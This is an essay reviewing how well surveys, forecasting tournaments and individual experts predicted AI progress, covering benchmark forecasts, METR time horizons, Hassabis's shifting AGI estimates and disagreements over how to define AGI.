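Surveys also reach researchers who would never announce a date in public. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and extended it to six conferences and journals in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

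| Year of survey | Respondents | Date with an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The expected date moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. But for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, the expected dates moved only a year earlier on average, so researchers changed their minds much more about the general question than about individual tasks.

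Other surveys don't show a steady trend toward earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median of 2040 to 2050, using a definition that required machines to do most human jobs, not all. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 changed their date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

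The wording of the question matters more than any of these shifts. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median date was 2116 instead of 2047. People asked to name a year for each probability gave an even chance within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Since researchers' answers can differ by decades depending on the question, a survey's median date is only a rough sign of what they believe.

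### Milestones that came early or late

The surveys are more useful on specific tasks, some of which AI has since mastered. For each task below, respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it.

| Task | Survey | Expected | What happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | Early 2020 | A program beat five top players at once in 2019 | On time |
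| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | Early 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 | About 3 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | OpenAI released 706 significant results in October 2026 | About 33 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 | About 24 years early |
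| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | Start of 2022 | Researchers still expected it to lie ahead in late 2023 | At least 2 years late |

The theorem milestone also requires AI to work alone and choose what to prove, so a strict judge might not count it yet, but the forecast was still decades off. Respondents in 2016 also expected that AI would not match the best students in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, until about 2050. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students.

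The researchers were worst at forecasting their own kind of work. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. AI has now advanced fastest in these fields.

### Forecasts of what AI could not do

Forecasts about the Olympiad were also one of the clearest failures of skepticism. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by July 2025, when it did so. The experts were closer, at 8.6%, but both groups thought it very unlikely.

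A later panel made the same kind of mistake about programming. Its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Later sets could be harder because the test's problems change over time, but on this set the model reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early.

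Other skeptics describe a limit of the method but give no date. Yuan Cao, for example, doubted that a language model alone could invent anything truly new. Without a test agreed in advance, he could dismiss almost any discovery, even OpenAI's faster way to multiply matrices, as a recombination of known ideas.

Some statements that people now treat as failed predictions only described the technology of their time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) mentions this alongside philosophical arguments that later failed, but accepts that it was true when he wrote it. Dreyfus was also the most substantial critic of early AI. He was right about the founders' deadlines, and Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

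### Extending the curves

Extending a trend has often predicted better than judgment. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, although their combined forecasts were much more accurate than most of their individual ones.

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how the year would go. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

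| Test | Score at the start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most of the scores more than doubled. The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

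Ho and colleagues published a forecast in late 2025 that we can now check. They expected the ability of the best models to keep rising by 0.55 a year on their scale, and they related ability C to METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about 3 hours. Fifteen months of progress would add 0.69 and raise the horizon to about 38 hours in November 2026. Ho and colleagues also give a rounded doubling time of about five months, which would raise it to 24 hours instead. METR reported up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

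Extrapolating from an older trend would have been much less accurate. *METR Time Horizons* cites METR's original estimate that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to only about 7 hours by November 2026. Extrapolation worked for people who used the faster trend that began in 2024, but nobody extending the earlier trend could have foreseen the speed-up.

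Even experts who knew about the faster trend expected too little progress. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert thought the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey had closed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times at Anthropic, with a range that started at 1.3.

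Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters in 2025, made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of 2026. She gave five an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance, so she expected about five to come true. She scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved the hardest Olympiad problem and probably made a simple visual novel. It had also arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, which she had given a 20% chance.

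Cotra thinks AI reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though not in every area. She had given an 80% chance that an AI agent would organize a child's birthday party from start to finish, but she found no clear case of this. Organizing a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond what agents could do, and she blames their lack of reliability and judgment. Naam similarly found that *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, greatly overestimated the length of the real office research tasks that agents can complete inside OpenAI.

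### Hassabis's shrinking estimate

Musk kept postponing his predicted date for self-driving, while Hassabis's predicted date for AGI moved closer throughout 2026. Hassabis's February estimate comes from Observer (2026), and his later ones come from an October report by the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻.

| When in 2026 | His estimate | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| February 18 | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 |
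| April | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029 to 2031 |
| October | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

In eight months, the middle of Hassabis's range moved from August 2032 to April 2029. Forecasters should change their dates when surprising evidence arrives, and there was plenty in 2026. But repeated changes in one direction can also mean that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly. If Hassabis could have guessed in February that he would soon choose an earlier date, he should have chosen it then.

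His estimates are at least harder to satisfy by changing the definition of AGI. In February he said AGI would come with "true creativity", which in science means posing the right questions and hypotheses as well as answering them. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard, because a person posed the question in 1859. If no AI has shown such creativity by October 2029, his latest forecast will have failed.

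### One model, two verdicts

Most forecasts of AGI have no such test. Brockman says the AGI era began with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus objected that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, 2026). Marcus published his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points.

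Predictions of AGI by the end of 2026 are right according to Brockman and wrong according to Marcus. Further tests of Astra would not settle this, because the two men disagree about what "AGI" means as well as what the model can do.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by naming a judge in advance. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The panel surveyed in April and May 2026 had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a system that:

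- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- costs no more than five times as much as the human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Hassabis expects AGI about twenty years earlier, even though his definition requires every cognitive ability of the human mind. Different definitions therefore don't fully explain the disagreement over dates.

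### Whose forecasts did better since 2020

People who expected rapid progress from known methods have clearly made better predictions about test scores and mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave an average chance of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad. The superforecasters, who expected slower progress, gave an average of 9.7%. Over all 38 questions with known answers, many of them about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

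The skeptics have been closer so far on work that involves other people, vague goals and many chances to make a mistake. Among AI's effects outside the tests, revenue is an exception. It was about twice what the 421 forecasters predicted, even though half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

A good record on benchmarks is much weaker support for a date for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 421 forecasters were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. But those who expected it later scored just as well. In terms of probability:

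new odds of an early date = old odds × (chance of these scores if early ÷ chance of these scores if late)

If people on both sides expected much the same scores, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. An important part of their disagreement is how much a benchmark score means. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made the same objection to METR's trend, arguing that it was little help in predicting when AGI would come.

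The record does count against people who named a specific barrier that AI then passed. Anyone who was sure that language models could never produce new mathematics should now be less sure of the models' other limits, especially where a computer can check the answer. To learn more about AGI, forecasters need questions that the two camps answer differently. Cotra's wedding question is a good example because a failure, such as a caterer not arriving, would be easy to notice.
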